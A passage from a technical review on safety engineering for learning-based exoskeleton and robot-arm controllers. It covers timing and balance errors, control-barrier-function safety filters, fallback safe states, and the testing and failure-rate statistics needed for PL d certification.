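
A stable exoskeleton can still perform the wrong movement. In Ma and colleagues' system, a written instruction specifies the task for the network. If someone enters the instruction for lifting a box while the wearer is trying to put one down, the controller will settle smoothly on a lifting motion. The stability proof guarantees that the device approaches its predicted angle, whether or not the wearer intends that movement.

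Devices that recognise the activity from sensors face the same problem, even though nobody enters a wrong word. *Deep Learning Models Optimization for Gait Phase Identification from EMG Data* describes networks that use the electrical activity of leg muscles to tell whether a foot is on the ground or swinging. The chosen network was right about 95 per cent of the time, but the developers only simulated live use, so that figure doesn't measure how a wearer would respond to an error. One wrong answer in 20 may be harmless if the errors occur as the foot lands, but an error in the middle of a step could bend a knee that is carrying the wearer's weight.

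Controllers that estimate joint moment do not need to classify the wearer's activity, but their estimates can be wrong. *Joint Moment Estimation for Hip Exoskeleton Control* (2024) warns that a model which generalises poorly may make the controller unstable and even cause a fall. The estimation error enters through the torque command, so a limit on stiffness does not contain it.

### Torque at the wrong moment

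Energy-based proofs do not rule out timing errors. If an exoskeleton pushes backwards while the leg swings forwards, it takes energy out of the leg, which satisfies any passivity condition but could trip the wearer.

An, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Assistance Delay on Joint Mechanics and Energetics*, varied the delay in a hip exoskeleton's torque from 40 to 320 milliseconds while eight healthy adults walked on the level, uphill and downhill. The exoskeleton supplied a fifth of the joint moment estimated by a neural network. The delay could not be shorter than about 40 milliseconds because the network needed about 10 and the filtering another 30. In pilot tests on level ground, wearers reported discomfort when the delay exceeded 320 milliseconds, about 29 per cent of a 1.1-second stride.

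Later torque reduced the hip's work by less, but the delay had no detectable effect on the wearers' energy use. Someone who monitors an adaptive controller by its energy savings might therefore miss a timing drift of a quarter of a stride. Slope had a larger effect on energy use. Compared with wearing the device at zero torque, assistance cut energy use by 9.75 per cent on the level and 7.20 per cent uphill, but average energy use rose by 1.23 per cent downhill. Walking downhill mainly requires the legs to absorb energy, and this controller mostly added it. An and colleagues trained a separate network for each slope, so these results do not include the effect of mistaking one slope for another.

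Balance needs its own measure, because training a network only to save energy does not steer it towards the settings that best steady the wearer. Tagliaferri and Kang made eight able-bodied adults slip on a treadmill while an overhead harness protected them. Ten milliseconds after each slip began, a hip exoskeleton applied a preset torque, with no learning involved. They varied the torque's strength and duration and measured the swing in the body's angular momentum, a common indicator of balance. Duration determined whether the torque steadied the wearers or made them less stable than they were without the device. The best settings differed considerably from person to person and reduced the swing by 25.7 per cent compared with a controller tuned to save energy.

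### What learned controllers have achieved on people

Two approaches from 2024 shaped the recent work. Luo and colleagues trained a hip exoskeleton controller entirely in simulation, and Molinaro and colleagues estimated joint moments. In their review of results at normal walking speed, Yuan and colleagues cite an energy saving of 24.3 per cent for Luo's device compared with wearing nothing, and 12.8 per cent for a joint-moment controller compared with wearing a device at zero torque. The choice of baseline makes a large difference, because wearing Yuan and colleagues' own 5.94-kilogram exoskeleton switched off raised energy use by 13.1 per cent.

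They tested two controllers on that device with the same eight healthy adults in one session. The staged controller reduced energy use by 19.7 per cent compared with the device switched off, and by 9.1 per cent compared with no device. Yuan, Wolf and colleagues (2026) report on the other controller, which they trained with a detailed model of the energy that muscles use, in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Co-Adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control (MARL-Exo)*. It reduced energy use by 18.3 per cent compared with the device switched off and by 7.4 per cent compared with no device, though the second reduction was not statistically significant. These averages don't show that every wearer benefited, since two of the eight used more energy with this controller than with no device, one of them by 4.9 per cent, although the staged controller had helped both.

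| Experiment | Wearers | Energy or balance result | Safety information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, elbow | One described; health not stated | 10.9% less energy than without the device | No statement on adverse events |
| An and colleagues, hip | Eight healthy adults | 9.75% less energy on the level than at zero torque | Discomfort above 320 ms in pilot tests |
| Yuan and colleagues, staged controller | Eight healthy adults | 9.1% less energy than without the device | All completed the main test; no safety intervention in a one-person outdoor test |
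| Yuan and colleagues, muscle-energy controller | The same eight | 7.4% less than without the device, not significant | Torque limit, emergency stop and constant supervision |
| Tagliaferri and Kang, preset torque | Eight able-bodied adults | 25.7% less swing than with an energy-tuned controller | Harness; some settings reduced balance |

The last column cannot replace a count of adverse events. Even if eight people finish a trial unharmed, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the risk of harm per person is about 31 per cent. None of the four hip experiments recruited people with impaired gaits, whose muscles may respond to a push quite differently. *Musculoskeletal Motion Imitation for Learning Joint-Agnostic Exoskeleton Controllers* (2026) includes impaired gaits, but in simulated wearers. Simulation is a sensible way to find bad controllers before anyone wears them, but how far it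 can replace trials depends on whether simulated wearers adapt as real ones do.

### When wearer and device adapt to each other

Yuan and colleagues trained a simulated person and an exoskeleton in stages so that they would adapt to each other. The person first learned to walk, then to carry the unpowered exoskeleton. Next, the person's behaviour stayed fixed while the exoskeleton learned when to push, with its torque capped at 6 newton-metres. The two learned together only in the last stage, with torque of up to 25 newton-metres.

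Without the last training stage, the exoskeleton pushed at its maximum for most of the stride and reversed abruptly as the foot left the ground, which Yuan and colleagues regard as a safety concern. Without the stage that taught timing, it learned to apply very little torque, which opposed the leg for 32 per cent of the stride, compared with 10 per cent after full training. These faults came from how the two learners influenced each other, so checking the exoskeleton's control law alone would not have revealed them.

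The human trials suggest that simulated wearers don't reliably predict how real wearers will move. With the muscle-energy controller, the simulation predicted that wearers would bend their hips slightly further forward than without the device. Real wearers bent them 20 degrees further, even though the real device was limited to 12 newton-metres and the simulated one to 18. The change did not make these volunteers unstable, but someone with a limited range of hip movement might not tolerate it.

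Both of Yuan and colleagues' controllers were frozen by the time people wore them, so only the wearers could adapt, after ten minutes of practice with each. On-device learning would let both sides adapt at once. A small model shows the danger. Suppose the torque arrives too late by an amount E. At each update the controller corrects a fraction a of the error, and the wearer corrects a fraction b by changing their stride. The error that remains is:

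E_next = (1 − a − b)·E

If one side alone corrected the whole error E, the error would vanish in one step, but if both sides correct all of it at once, it becomes −E. Torque that was too late is now too early by the same amount, and the next correction makes it too late again. If a and b are the fractions of the error that the two sides correct at each step, the error shrinks only if a + b is more than 0 and less than 2.

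The fraction of the error that a real wearer corrects changes with practice, fatigue and attention. A maker can allow for this by choosing a small value of *a*, the fraction the controller corrects at each update. With *a* at a tenth, even a wearer who corrects the whole error would leave only a tenth of it, with the sign reversed. But if the wearer does not adapt at all, the error would take 22 updates to fall below a tenth of its original size.

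## Enforcing limits while the controller runs

After setting limits on force, speed and stiffness, a manufacturer needs a way to enforce them while the machine runs. It can either rely on the learned controller to keep within the limits or add a simpler, separately verified layer that checks each command before it reaches the motors.

### Why makers separate the learned part

Trusting the controller requires evidence that it rarely fails. PL d permits at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. By the rule of three, showing that rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or over 340 years for one machine running continuously. A thousand machines could do it in about four months, but the evidence would cover only the controller as it was during those months, so the maker would have to start again after any update, including changes learned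 on the device.

A separate layer avoids this problem because its limits hold for any command the controller produces. However, it protects people only against hazards it measures, and it sometimes interrupts useful motion.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that separation works only if the checking layer has valid limits, responds in time and fails for different reasons than the controller. Designers can easily overlook the last condition. If the controller and a speed monitor read the same joint sensor and it sticks at one value, both register the arm as stationary. A shared power supply can also cause errors in processors that are otherwise separate.

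### From end stops to safety filters

The simplest layers contain no software. A mechanical end stop keeps an exoskeleton's knee from bending backwards, and a small motor cannot exceed its own maximum torque, whatever the controller learns. But an end stop has to allow the largest movement any task needs, so it does little to prevent harmful movements within that range.

A torque limit in software is easier to adjust than one built into the hardware. *SMAT* (2026), which describes staged training for a hip exoskeleton, uses a network that outputs a number between −1 and 1. Software multiplies this number by a preset limit, which was 10 or 15 newton-metres in the human trials. *Reinforcement-Learning-Based Assistance Reduces Squat Effort with a Modular Hip–Knee Exoskeleton* (2026) describes a device that limited assistance to 10 newton-metres per joint, although its motors could briefly reach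 25. An error in the limiting software could therefore briefly expose the wearer to two and a half times the intended maximum. Smaller motors would prevent this, but they would leave no extra torque for wearers who need more help.

Both devices also had a manual stop, which on the hip-knee exoskeleton was a handheld power switch. A switch can end a movement that is going wrong, but it cannot prevent an impact, because the force on a struck hand can peak within four milliseconds, long before anyone could react.

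Automatic monitors, such as the speed monitor on the screwdriver-passing arm, respond faster and stop the machine when it exceeds a limit. A safety filter checks each command and changes or blocks any that would break a limit, so the arm can often slow down instead of stopping.

### A control barrier function in one dimension

Many safety filters use a control barrier function, a formula that measures how far the machine is from breaking a limit. Suppose an arm must keep its gripper at least 0.10 metres from a worker's face. If d is the distance between them, the barrier function is:

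h = d − 0.10

The safe set contains every position where h is zero or more. To keep the arm in this set, the filter limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −γ·h

The designer chooses the constant γ, which sets how quickly the arm may use up the remaining distance. If the worker keeps still and the gripper approaches at speed u, then h falls at the rate u, and the condition becomes u ≤ γ·h. The table uses a γ of 2 per second and a learned controller that always commands a speed of 0.5 metres per second.

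| Distance to face (m) | h (m) | Highest permitted approach speed (m/s) | Speed after filtering (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.10, a retreat |

The filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies the condition. At half a metre it changes nothing, and at 0.20 metres it reduces the commanded speed by 0.3 metres per second. With several joints and several limits, software solves a small optimisation problem in every control cycle to find the permitted command closest to the requested one. An arm that always moves at the highest permitted speed gets steadily slower, since h shrinks in proportion to e^(−γt). If h starts at 0.40 metres, it falls to about 0.05 metres after one second and never reaches zero.

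A larger γ lets the arm approach faster and slow down later, so γ must match how hard the arm can brake. Following the limit from h = 0.40 metres requires a deceleration of γ²·h, which is 1.6 m/s² when γ is 2. When γ is 4, it is 6.4 m/s², and an arm limited to 2.5 m/s² would overshoot. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) states the general requirement: a barrier represents physical safety only if its safe set excludes every state that counts as a failure. A gripper 0.15 metres from the face satisfies h ≥ 0, but if it is moving too fast to stop in time, a collision is already unavoidable.

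If the worker also leans towards the arm at speed w, the condition becomes u ≤ γ·h − w. At a distance of 0.20 metres and a leaning speed of 0.5 metres per second, the arm has to retreat at 0.3 metres per second at least. The filter can only command this if it has the worker's speed as an input.

### Encoding the separation rule of ISO 10218

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to speed and separation monitoring. Its barrier function is the smallest predicted gap between the arm and the person if the arm braked now, minus a required gap of 0.25 metres.

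With their parameters, an arm approaching at 0.8 metres per second takes 0.15 seconds to react, then brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. It stops after 0.47 seconds, having travelled 0.25 metres. A person who keeps walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.75 metres in that time. These distances plus the required gap mean the arm has to start braking when the two are 1.25 metres apart.

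A conventional filter assumes that the person walks at a constant speed. Parma and colleagues also use the person's measured acceleration. If the person were slowing down at 2 metres per second squared, they would cover only 0.53 metres, and the arm would not have to act until they were 1.03 metres away.

They tested two controllers with this barrier. One follows the requested motion as closely as the barrier allows and may leave the planned path. The other can also slow down along the path, and it has to stay close to that path. In simulated runs of 15,000 seconds with recorded human movements, they compared both with a conventional filter:

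| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached | Average speed, share of planned speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional separation filter | 41 | 100% | 15% |
| Barrier, free to leave the path | 994 | 62.91% | Not applicable |
| Barrier, kept near the path | 789 | 92.91% | 81% |

The first barrier controller achieved less than its 994 laps suggest, because it missed more than a third of its waypoints and swerved into the operator's workspace. The second controller is more useful, though its advantage over the conventional filter may be smaller at a real bench. It completed 19 times as many laps as the filter at only about five times the average speed, which suggests that the filter also lost time for reasons other than its lower speed.

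On a real UR10e arm, with a camera tracking a person, the barrier value sometimes became negative while the arm was still moving towards the person. When someone approached quickly, the arm could not reverse in time. Parma and colleagues call this a potentially hazardous state and suggest a larger required gap. Their conclusion that the method "mathematically guarantees safety" therefore holds only while the arm can physically satisfy the condition.

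The computer also missed its two-millisecond deadline in 0.0004 per cent of cycles, or about seven times an hour, and the arm then repeated its previous command. One repeated command moves an arm by a millimetre or two, which the required gap is large enough to allow. But the solver ran in Python on a desktop processor, and that setup gives no basis for claiming PL d. An integrator could use such a filter to avoid unnecessary stops and keep a conventional safety-rated stop as a backup.

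### Training an arm to touch gently

A separation barrier would prevent a handover, so a filter for intended contact has to limit something else, such as kinetic energy. In *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation*, Zanella, Roozing and Califano (2026) limit only the energy of motion towards the expected contact. Suppose an arm with an effective mass of 5 kilograms moves sideways at 0.9 metres per second and towards a hand at 0.3. Its total energy is 2.25 joules, but only 0.23 joules come from its motion towards the hand. A limit on total energy would also slow the sideways motion, and even a retreat. In tests on a real arm, the directional filter allowed about four times the peak speed for the same energy limit. The filter depends on knowing where contact will occur, so the robot's elbow could exceed the limit if it hit someone from another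 direction.

In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) combined a simpler energy filter with training that rewards gentle contact. Their UR3e arm picks small objects, such as screws, from a person's open palm. They trained the policy by trial and error in simulation, penalising forces above 50 newtons. A version rewarded only for reaching the hand exceeded that force in 52 per cent of simulated runs. Rewarding gentle contact reduced the share to 13 per cent, and further rewards for smooth movement and a slower final approach cut it to 0.2 per cent.

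Mulkana and colleagues acknowledge that the training guarantees nothing, so they added a filter that caps kinetic energy at 0.30 joules. The cap holds for any policy if the assumed mass is right and the arm follows its commands. They assumed a mass of 0.93 kilograms, which allows a speed of up to 0.80 metres per second. If a hand actually felt a mass of 3 kilograms, the arm would carry 0.97 joules at that speed, more than three times the cap.

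They also infer that the energy cap keeps the force below 50 newtons, but this does not follow from the collision model used for contact limits. With the mass they use, and the specification's stiffness and mass for a hand, an impact at the highest permitted speed would produce about 133 newtons. That is below the ISO impact limit for the back of the hand but well above their own limit.

The hardware results are still encouraging. In 360 handovers with 12 people, every measured force stayed below 10 newtons, and 95 per cent of the peaks were under 7. The wrist sensor took a reading every four milliseconds, so it may have understated very short impacts. Participants were told to be cautious, and some adjusted their hands to help the gripper. Mulkana and colleagues compared the policy with and without the filter only in simulation, so the hardware trials cannot separate the filter's effect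 from that of the training.

### Learning which states still allow a stop

A robot arm 10 centimetres above a bench is safe if it is descending at 0.5 metres per second and can brake at 2.5 metres per second squared, because it needs only 5 centimetres to stop. At 1 metre per second it would need 20 centimetres and would hit the bench. For an arm with six joints, the boundary between safe and unsafe states is too complicated to calculate exactly. Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, trained a neural network to estimate it from 600,000 computed examples. Given the joint angles and the direction of movement, the network predicts the highest speed from which the arm can still stop in time.

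Lunardi and colleagues use a controller that plans a robot arm's motion a short distance ahead. Each plan must pass through a state that a trained network classes as safe, meaning that the arm can stop from there without breaking its limits. If the controller can't find a new plan, the arm follows the previous one and then switches to a separately computed stopping motion. They prove that the arm never breaks its limits if every state classed as safe really does allow such a stop, the computer finds the stopping motion in time and the model of the arm is exact. They cannot guarantee the first condition for a trained network.

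Shrinking the learned safe set by a margin of more than 30 per cent kept failures below 2 per cent of simulated tasks in the best version. A much simpler controller, which requires every plan to end at a standstill, never failed in the simulations. It followed its target less well, scoring more than 30 per cent worse than the best possible, compared with 15 to 18 per cent for the learned sets. That loss of performance may be worth accepting where a person depends on the limit. A learned safe set also gives a neural network a protective role, which has the legal consequences of any learned safety function.

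In a hardware test, a Unitree Z1 arm followed a box in a person's hand while keeping 15 centimetres away, and it respected all its limits. The joints had high friction, so the planner used its own predictions instead of the arm's measured position. The test therefore shows that the method can run on a real arm, but not that it can correct for disturbances. The limits covered joint ranges and fixed obstacles but not contact force, so the method would need substantial additions before it could protect someone during a handover.

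### Cameras with error bounds

Conformal prediction uses past prediction errors to set a safety margin. Suppose a camera system has predicted the position of a wrist 999 times, and researchers know the true position each time. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and find that the 990th is six centimetres. A sphere with a radius of six centimetres around the next prediction will contain the wrist with at least 99 per cent probability, as long as the next case resembles the earlier ones. The method works with any predictor, including a neural network whose internal workings nobody can inspect.

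In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) put such spheres around 13 joints of the body and predict them 0.4 seconds ahead. The spheres feed into SARA shield, a filter described in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024). Before each small movement, SARA shield calculates how the arm would come to a complete stop afterward and everywhere the person could be by then. The arm makes the movement only if the movement and the stop together are safe. Otherwise, it carries out the last stop that passed the check. If the arm starts at rest, it always has a verified stop available.

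The original SARA shield allows contact if the arm's energy is low enough, with stricter limits where the arm could clamp a body part. The camera version was tested with a simpler rule that allows no contact while the arm is moving. Its proof assumes known bounds on sensor error, delay and human speed.

Thumm and colleagues estimate the rate of dangerous failures by multiplying the number of checks per hour, the share of predictions that fail, and the chance that a failed prediction is dangerous. SARA shield makes 900,000 checks an hour. In 1.3 per cent of test cases, at least one joint lay outside its sphere at some point in the prediction. To estimate how often such an error is dangerous, they replayed the failed predictions at 265 billion random positions around a simulated arm and counted four dangerous failures. They put the overall rate at no more than 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures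 per hour with 99.999 per cent confidence, just within the range for PL d.

That confidence applies only to the conditions they tested. The test data came from one person and the calibration data from another, so the result is little evidence about people who move differently. They also removed movements faster than 2 metres per second. In the simulation, the person was in the arm's path for only 2.3 minutes an hour. A worker at a shared bench might be in its path for the whole hour, and if the risk grew in proportion, the rate would be about 26 times higher and far outside PL d.

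Thumm and colleagues state that the failure estimate alone is not enough for PL d. The standard also requires a suitable control architecture and measures against hardware and software faults, while their system has a single channel with no backup. In every test on a real Franka arm, the robot stopped before the operator could reach it. That setup used one depth camera, but the failure estimate is based on two, so it does not directly apply to these tests.

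### How a filter fails

A filter can enforce its formula perfectly and still let someone get hurt if the formula doesn't accurately describe the robot. *Safe Physical Interaction of All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulators via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) partly addresses this by setting the boundary a fixed distance inside the real wall and ceiling, and by allowing for an arm that follows its commands imperfectly. Such a margin covers errors only up to the size the designer expected, so if an arm learns to carry a heavier workpiece, its braking distance may exceed the margin.

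The model of the person can be wrong too. In their review of contact limits, Zanella and colleagues note that the collision formula uses the robot's speed relative to the person. If the limit for a chest impact is 0.63 metres per second and the worker leans toward the arm at 0.5, the arm may move toward the worker at only 0.13. SARA shield relies on the assumption that people do not actively move into a harmful contact, which is reasonable for an attentive worker but less so for someone who stumbles.

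Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* that the equations of motion change abruptly when an arm goes from moving freely to sticking or sliding against a surface. A single smooth barrier function often does not stay valid across these changes. A filter that is correct before a handover may therefore need a different barrier once the gripper touches the person's hand.

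Delay makes every measured distance out of date. The camera system of Thumm and colleagues took a median of 66 milliseconds to produce a prediction. In that time, a hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 13 centimetres, more than the 10-centimetre gap in the face example. A filter can compensate by predicting further ahead. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) reports that in simulations of a small two-rotor aircraft with unmodelled delays, the filter with the longer prediction stayed within all its limits.

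The filter in *Can I join you?* (2026), which is designed to keep humanoid robots apart, updates at fixed intervals and treats a human-operated robot as stationary between updates. Its developers therefore describe it as a safety intervention, not a guarantee against collisions.

While a filter is correcting commands, it is part of the feedback loop and can cause oscillations. For example, an arm might approach, retreat in response to late data, and approach again. A maker who checks stability only while the filter is idle would miss these oscillations. *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (2026) shows how to calculate how much delay and other error the loop tolerates while the filter is active.

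Limits can also conflict. If a balance filter requires 20 newton-metres to prevent a fall and a torque limit allows only 10, no command satisfies both. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate the states in which the limits are compatible for simple linear systems. This is much harder for a walking exoskeleton, so the designer has to decide in advance which limit to relax, rather than leave the choice to an optimiser that may find no solution mid-stride.

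Failures are hardest to detect when the filter works as intended. An arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms that closes on a trapped hand at 2 centimetres per second has a kinetic energy of only 0.002 joules, so an energy filter does not intervene as the motors press harder. Similarly, a torque limit on an exoskeleton does not detect rubbing straps or pushes that last longer. An adaptive controller can drift towards such harm without triggering the filter, because nothing the filter measures has changed.

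### Choosing the safe state

When a filter finds no acceptable command, or a monitor detects a fault, the machine goes to its safe state. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, warns that stopping an industrial robot partway through an action can itself create a risk. The right response depends on what the machine is holding and, for an exoskeleton, on whether the wearer can stand unaided.

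| Safe state | Where it works | How it can cause harm | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and lock the brakes | Arm with nobody in contact | Keeps a hand trapped; locks a leg in mid-step | Working brakes, but no motor power |
| Go limp | Exoskeleton whose wearer can stand alone | A raised arm drops; a dependent wearer collapses | Joints that move freely without power |
| Hold position | Wearer standing on both feet; arm carrying a heavy part | Pressure on a trapped body part continues | Power, sensors and a working joint controller |
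| Sit down under control | Dependent wearer with a seat behind them | A fall if the seat is missing or balance fails | Several seconds of power, balance control and a known seat position |

A trapped hand is the difficult case for a robot arm. If the brakes lock while the arm is pressing with 100 newtons, much of that force may remain until someone frees the hand. Turning the motors off with the brakes released removes the motors' push, but an arm above the hand would then rest its weight on the hand. Backing the arm away a few centimetres is often better, but the controller then needs information about which direction leads away from the hand and whether anyone is standing in the way.

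Turning off assistance is a suitable fallback for many partial-assistance exoskeletons. The ankle device in *Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control* (2025) compares current sensor data with its training data and switches to a fallback, such as no assistance, when they differ substantially. This protects a healthy wearer from a badly timed push during an unfamiliar movement. Someone who relies on the assistance could fall if this check turns it off, so the assistance may need to fade over a fraction of a second or continue.

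Indirect evidence from humanoid robots also counts against cutting motor torque to zero when nobody else can support the weight. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), a robot that did this during a fall had higher accelerations and joint forces than versions that controlled their descent. The results suggest that a controlled descent is worth developing, but they don't show how much it would reduce a wearer's injuries, because the robot had no person inside.

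Locking an exoskeleton's joints can be dangerous. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (2024) describes a staged accident in which a worker fell after his exoskeleton lost all power while he was lifting a box. The investigators recommended a fail-safe system to prevent the exoskeleton from freezing under load when power fails. If the arms went limp at once, the box could drop onto the worker, so a mechanical damper may be better because it would let the arms sink slowly and work without electricity.

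A controlled sit is the most demanding option. Lowering an 80-kilogram person by 40 centimetres releases about 310 joules, which the motors or dampers have to absorb. The exoskeleton also has to keep its balance and find the seat. If the fault is in the learned controller, separate software has to do all this, and it needs its own power reserve in case the main battery fails. Early developers of self-balancing exoskeletons relied on external protection instead. In the trials described in *Feedback Control of an Exoskeleton for Paraplegics*, an assistant stood on each side of the patient, ready to catch the device by its handles, and a safety cable ran to an overhead rail.

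The method behind SARA shield is harder to apply to walking. A robot arm can usually stop within half a second, and the filter can verify the stop before every movement. A walking exoskeleton with one foot in the air may have no stable posture to stop in. Its filter would have to allow a step only if a backup controller could take over when the learned controller failed partway through, finish the step, and leave the wearer standing on both feet.

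## Testing the controller and arguing that it is safe

Limits, stability proofs and backup controllers all depend on assumptions about the machine and the person, which the manufacturer has to test. A tester can repeat a fixed program's behaviour until the results are convincing, but an adaptive controller can behave in many ways, including some that never occur during testing.

### What the tests have to cover

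Pagliarani and colleagues argue that a safety claim should name the intended users, task, environment and permitted kinds of contact, along with any training or protective equipment it assumes. A tester can use the same list to plan tests, adding faults, misuse and every setting that adaptation can reach. For a hip exoskeleton, it might look like this:

| What varies | Examples | What testers easily miss |
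|---|---|---|
| Wearer | Height, weight, weakness on one side | The same wearer after half an hour, when tired |
| Task | Walking, turning, sitting down | The change from one task to the next |
| Surface | Hard floor, carpet, ramp | The step from one surface to another |
| Fault | Stuck sensor, late data, low battery | A fault that occurs while the controller is learning |
| Misuse | Loose strap, another person's settings | Two kinds of misuse at once |
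| Learned settings | Torque, start and length of the push | Harmful values in the middle of the range |

Six kinds of wearer, five tasks, four surfaces, eight faults or kinds of misuse, and three learned settings with five values each give 120,000 combinations. Testing them all at two minutes each would take 4,000 hours, or about two working years.

When harm rises steadily with a setting, as contact force does with a robot's speed, the tester can try just the highest value. But the tester has to check the timing of a push in small steps across the whole permitted range, because a push at either end may be harmless while one in the middle could arrive just as the foot leaves the ground.

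The order of events in a test also matters, because a test that always began from factory settings would miss the forgetting that Song and Kang measured after a change of speed or slope. If a network keeps learning in use, the tester can only cover the outputs that a fixed limit allows.

### Simulation with modelled people

Simulation is the cheapest way to test thousands of combinations, and nobody gets hurt. In *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) modelled a worker who brings parts to a robot arm while a driverless cart takes the finished ones away. The worker has four possible actions and performs six in a row, which gives 4,096 sequences. Only 266 are feasible because, for example, the worker cannot put down a part before picking it up.

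Huck and colleagues deliberately built safety flaws into this workplace. Their software ran the feasible sequences, starting with those closest to the correct one, and then varied the walking speed and the position of the part in those that looked riskiest. With 500 runs, it found an average of 34 hazardous sequences, while a random search found 26.7. With 300 runs, it had no advantage, finding an average of 16.9 to the random search's 17.2. They stress that the method can find violations but cannot guarantee that none remain.

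Two of their simplifications would be a problem for an arm that learns. First, they assume that the robot always reacts the same way to the same behaviour, which is reasonable for a pre-programmed machine. For a learning arm, a tester would have to repeat the sequences from many learned states, and 20 saved states would require 5,320 runs. Second, their risk score is zero whenever the robot moves below a chosen speed, typically 250 millimetres per second. An arm that slowly pinned a hand against the bench would never count as a hazard, so the score would need to include force at low speed.

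Exoskeletons are harder to simulate because the simulation must also model how the wearer reacts to each push. Yuan and colleagues' simulation, for instance, did not predict how far real wearers would bend their hips. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which sets out a method for building safety arguments, requires evidence that a simulator represents real operation. It warns that sensor noise and changes in friction as parts wear are very difficult to simulate. Zhang and colleagues add that detailed data on contact failures and near misses are scarce, so developers have little to check a simulator against in the situations that matter most.

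### Bench tests and deliberate faults

Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots*, recommend using dummies and simulators instead of people for all safety tests during development. They report that COVR, a European project, had published 19 test protocols by then. Each protocol defines a target behaviour, such as keeping a joint within its range of movement, and explains the conditions, instruments and procedure for testing it. Because the protocols test the whole machine, a maker can use the same one whether a mechanical stop or a neural network produces the behaviour.

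To check the range of movement, a tester could strap the exoskeleton to an instrumented dummy leg, command a movement past the exoskeleton's limit and record the angle of the dummy's joint. The exoskeleton's own joint sensor is not enough, because its reading differs from the dummy's angle when a strap slips or the joints are out of line. Because a dummy does not tire, a tester could also test every combination of the 125 sets of learned values from the earlier example and the eight faults, which would take about 33 hours.

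The dummy will not tense its muscles or change its stride as a person might, so the results cover only the machine's behavior. Without accepted force limits for straps and joints, a tester may measure precisely how hard a cuff pulls and still not know whether the pull is harmful.

In fault injection, testers break something on purpose and observe the result. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) describes a moderately critical program whose developer had explicitly tried to avoid depending on GPS signals and was sure that it did not. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. The method is limited because testers inject only the faults they think of.

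With an exoskeleton, testers might freeze a hip sensor, delay its data or disconnect the battery mid-step. If the controller learns, the test has to continue after the fault ends. Suppose a heel sensor reports every heel strike slightly late for ten minutes. A controller that updates at every third heel strike, as Song and Kang's does, would make about 180 updates from wrong data and might keep pushing at the wrong moment after the sensor recovered.

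### Trials with healthy and intended users

Trials with healthy people can reveal discomfort and gross errors before a patient wears the device, but developers sometimes conclude far too much from them. *Design and motion control of exoskeleton robot for paralyzed lower limb rehabilitation* reports that experiments with three healthy people, aged 24, 25 and 50, verified the safety, stability and reliability of an exoskeleton for people with paralysed legs. Even if all three were unharmed, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the risk of harm to similar people is 63 per cent. The three wearers could also feel pain, resist a bad movement and catch themselves, which many intended users cannot do.

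In *Ergonomic dual four-bar linkage knee exoskeleton for stair ascent assistance*, the only participant was one of the developers. Testing on a developer is sensible for a first prototype, but a developer knows how the device should move and may adjust to it without noticing.

Testing with intended users shows what happens to the people at risk. Bessler and colleagues counted about 17 adverse events per 100 people trained in stationary gait robots, most of which affected soft tissue, muscles, bones or joints. Even a small trial will usually detect harms this common. A trial of 30 people has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one case of an event that affects one wearer in ten, but a 3 per cent chance if the event affects one in a thousand.

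Letting the controller adapt freely can make a trial look better than it should, because most wearers will probably end up near the setting that suits them best and the trial will provide little evidence about the worst settings. Researchers therefore have to impose unfavourable settings, with a harness and in small steps. They should report the largest forces as well as the averages because, as Pagliarani and colleagues point out, a single unexplained force spike may matter more than many normal trials.

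### Three million hours

The three million hours needed to support PL d at 95 per cent confidence come from applying the rule of three to hours instead of users. For 99 per cent confidence, Ladkin gives 4.6 million hours. One dangerous failure during the test would raise the 95 per cent requirement to 4.7 million hours, and two would raise it to 6.3 million.

A controller that only just met the target would have a 5 per cent chance of passing this test, which requires three million hours without a dangerous failure. One with a tenth of the failure rate would pass about three times in four.

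A clinical trial falls far short of these numbers. Suppose 24 people, the number expected to finish the Eve trial, each walked for ten hours without a dangerous failure. The upper limit on the failure rate would be 3/240 per hour, or one failure in 80 hours, which is 12,500 times the target. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, recommends probabilistic testing but states that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

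The calculation also relies on conditions that an adaptive controller easily breaks. According to Ladkin, the inputs during the test must have the same distribution as those in later use, the chance of failure must not depend on what the software did before, and the testers must detect every failure. A controller that learns can break the second condition because its past operation changes how it behaves. It is also doubtful that testers would detect every failure, since some wearers discovered their fractures late.

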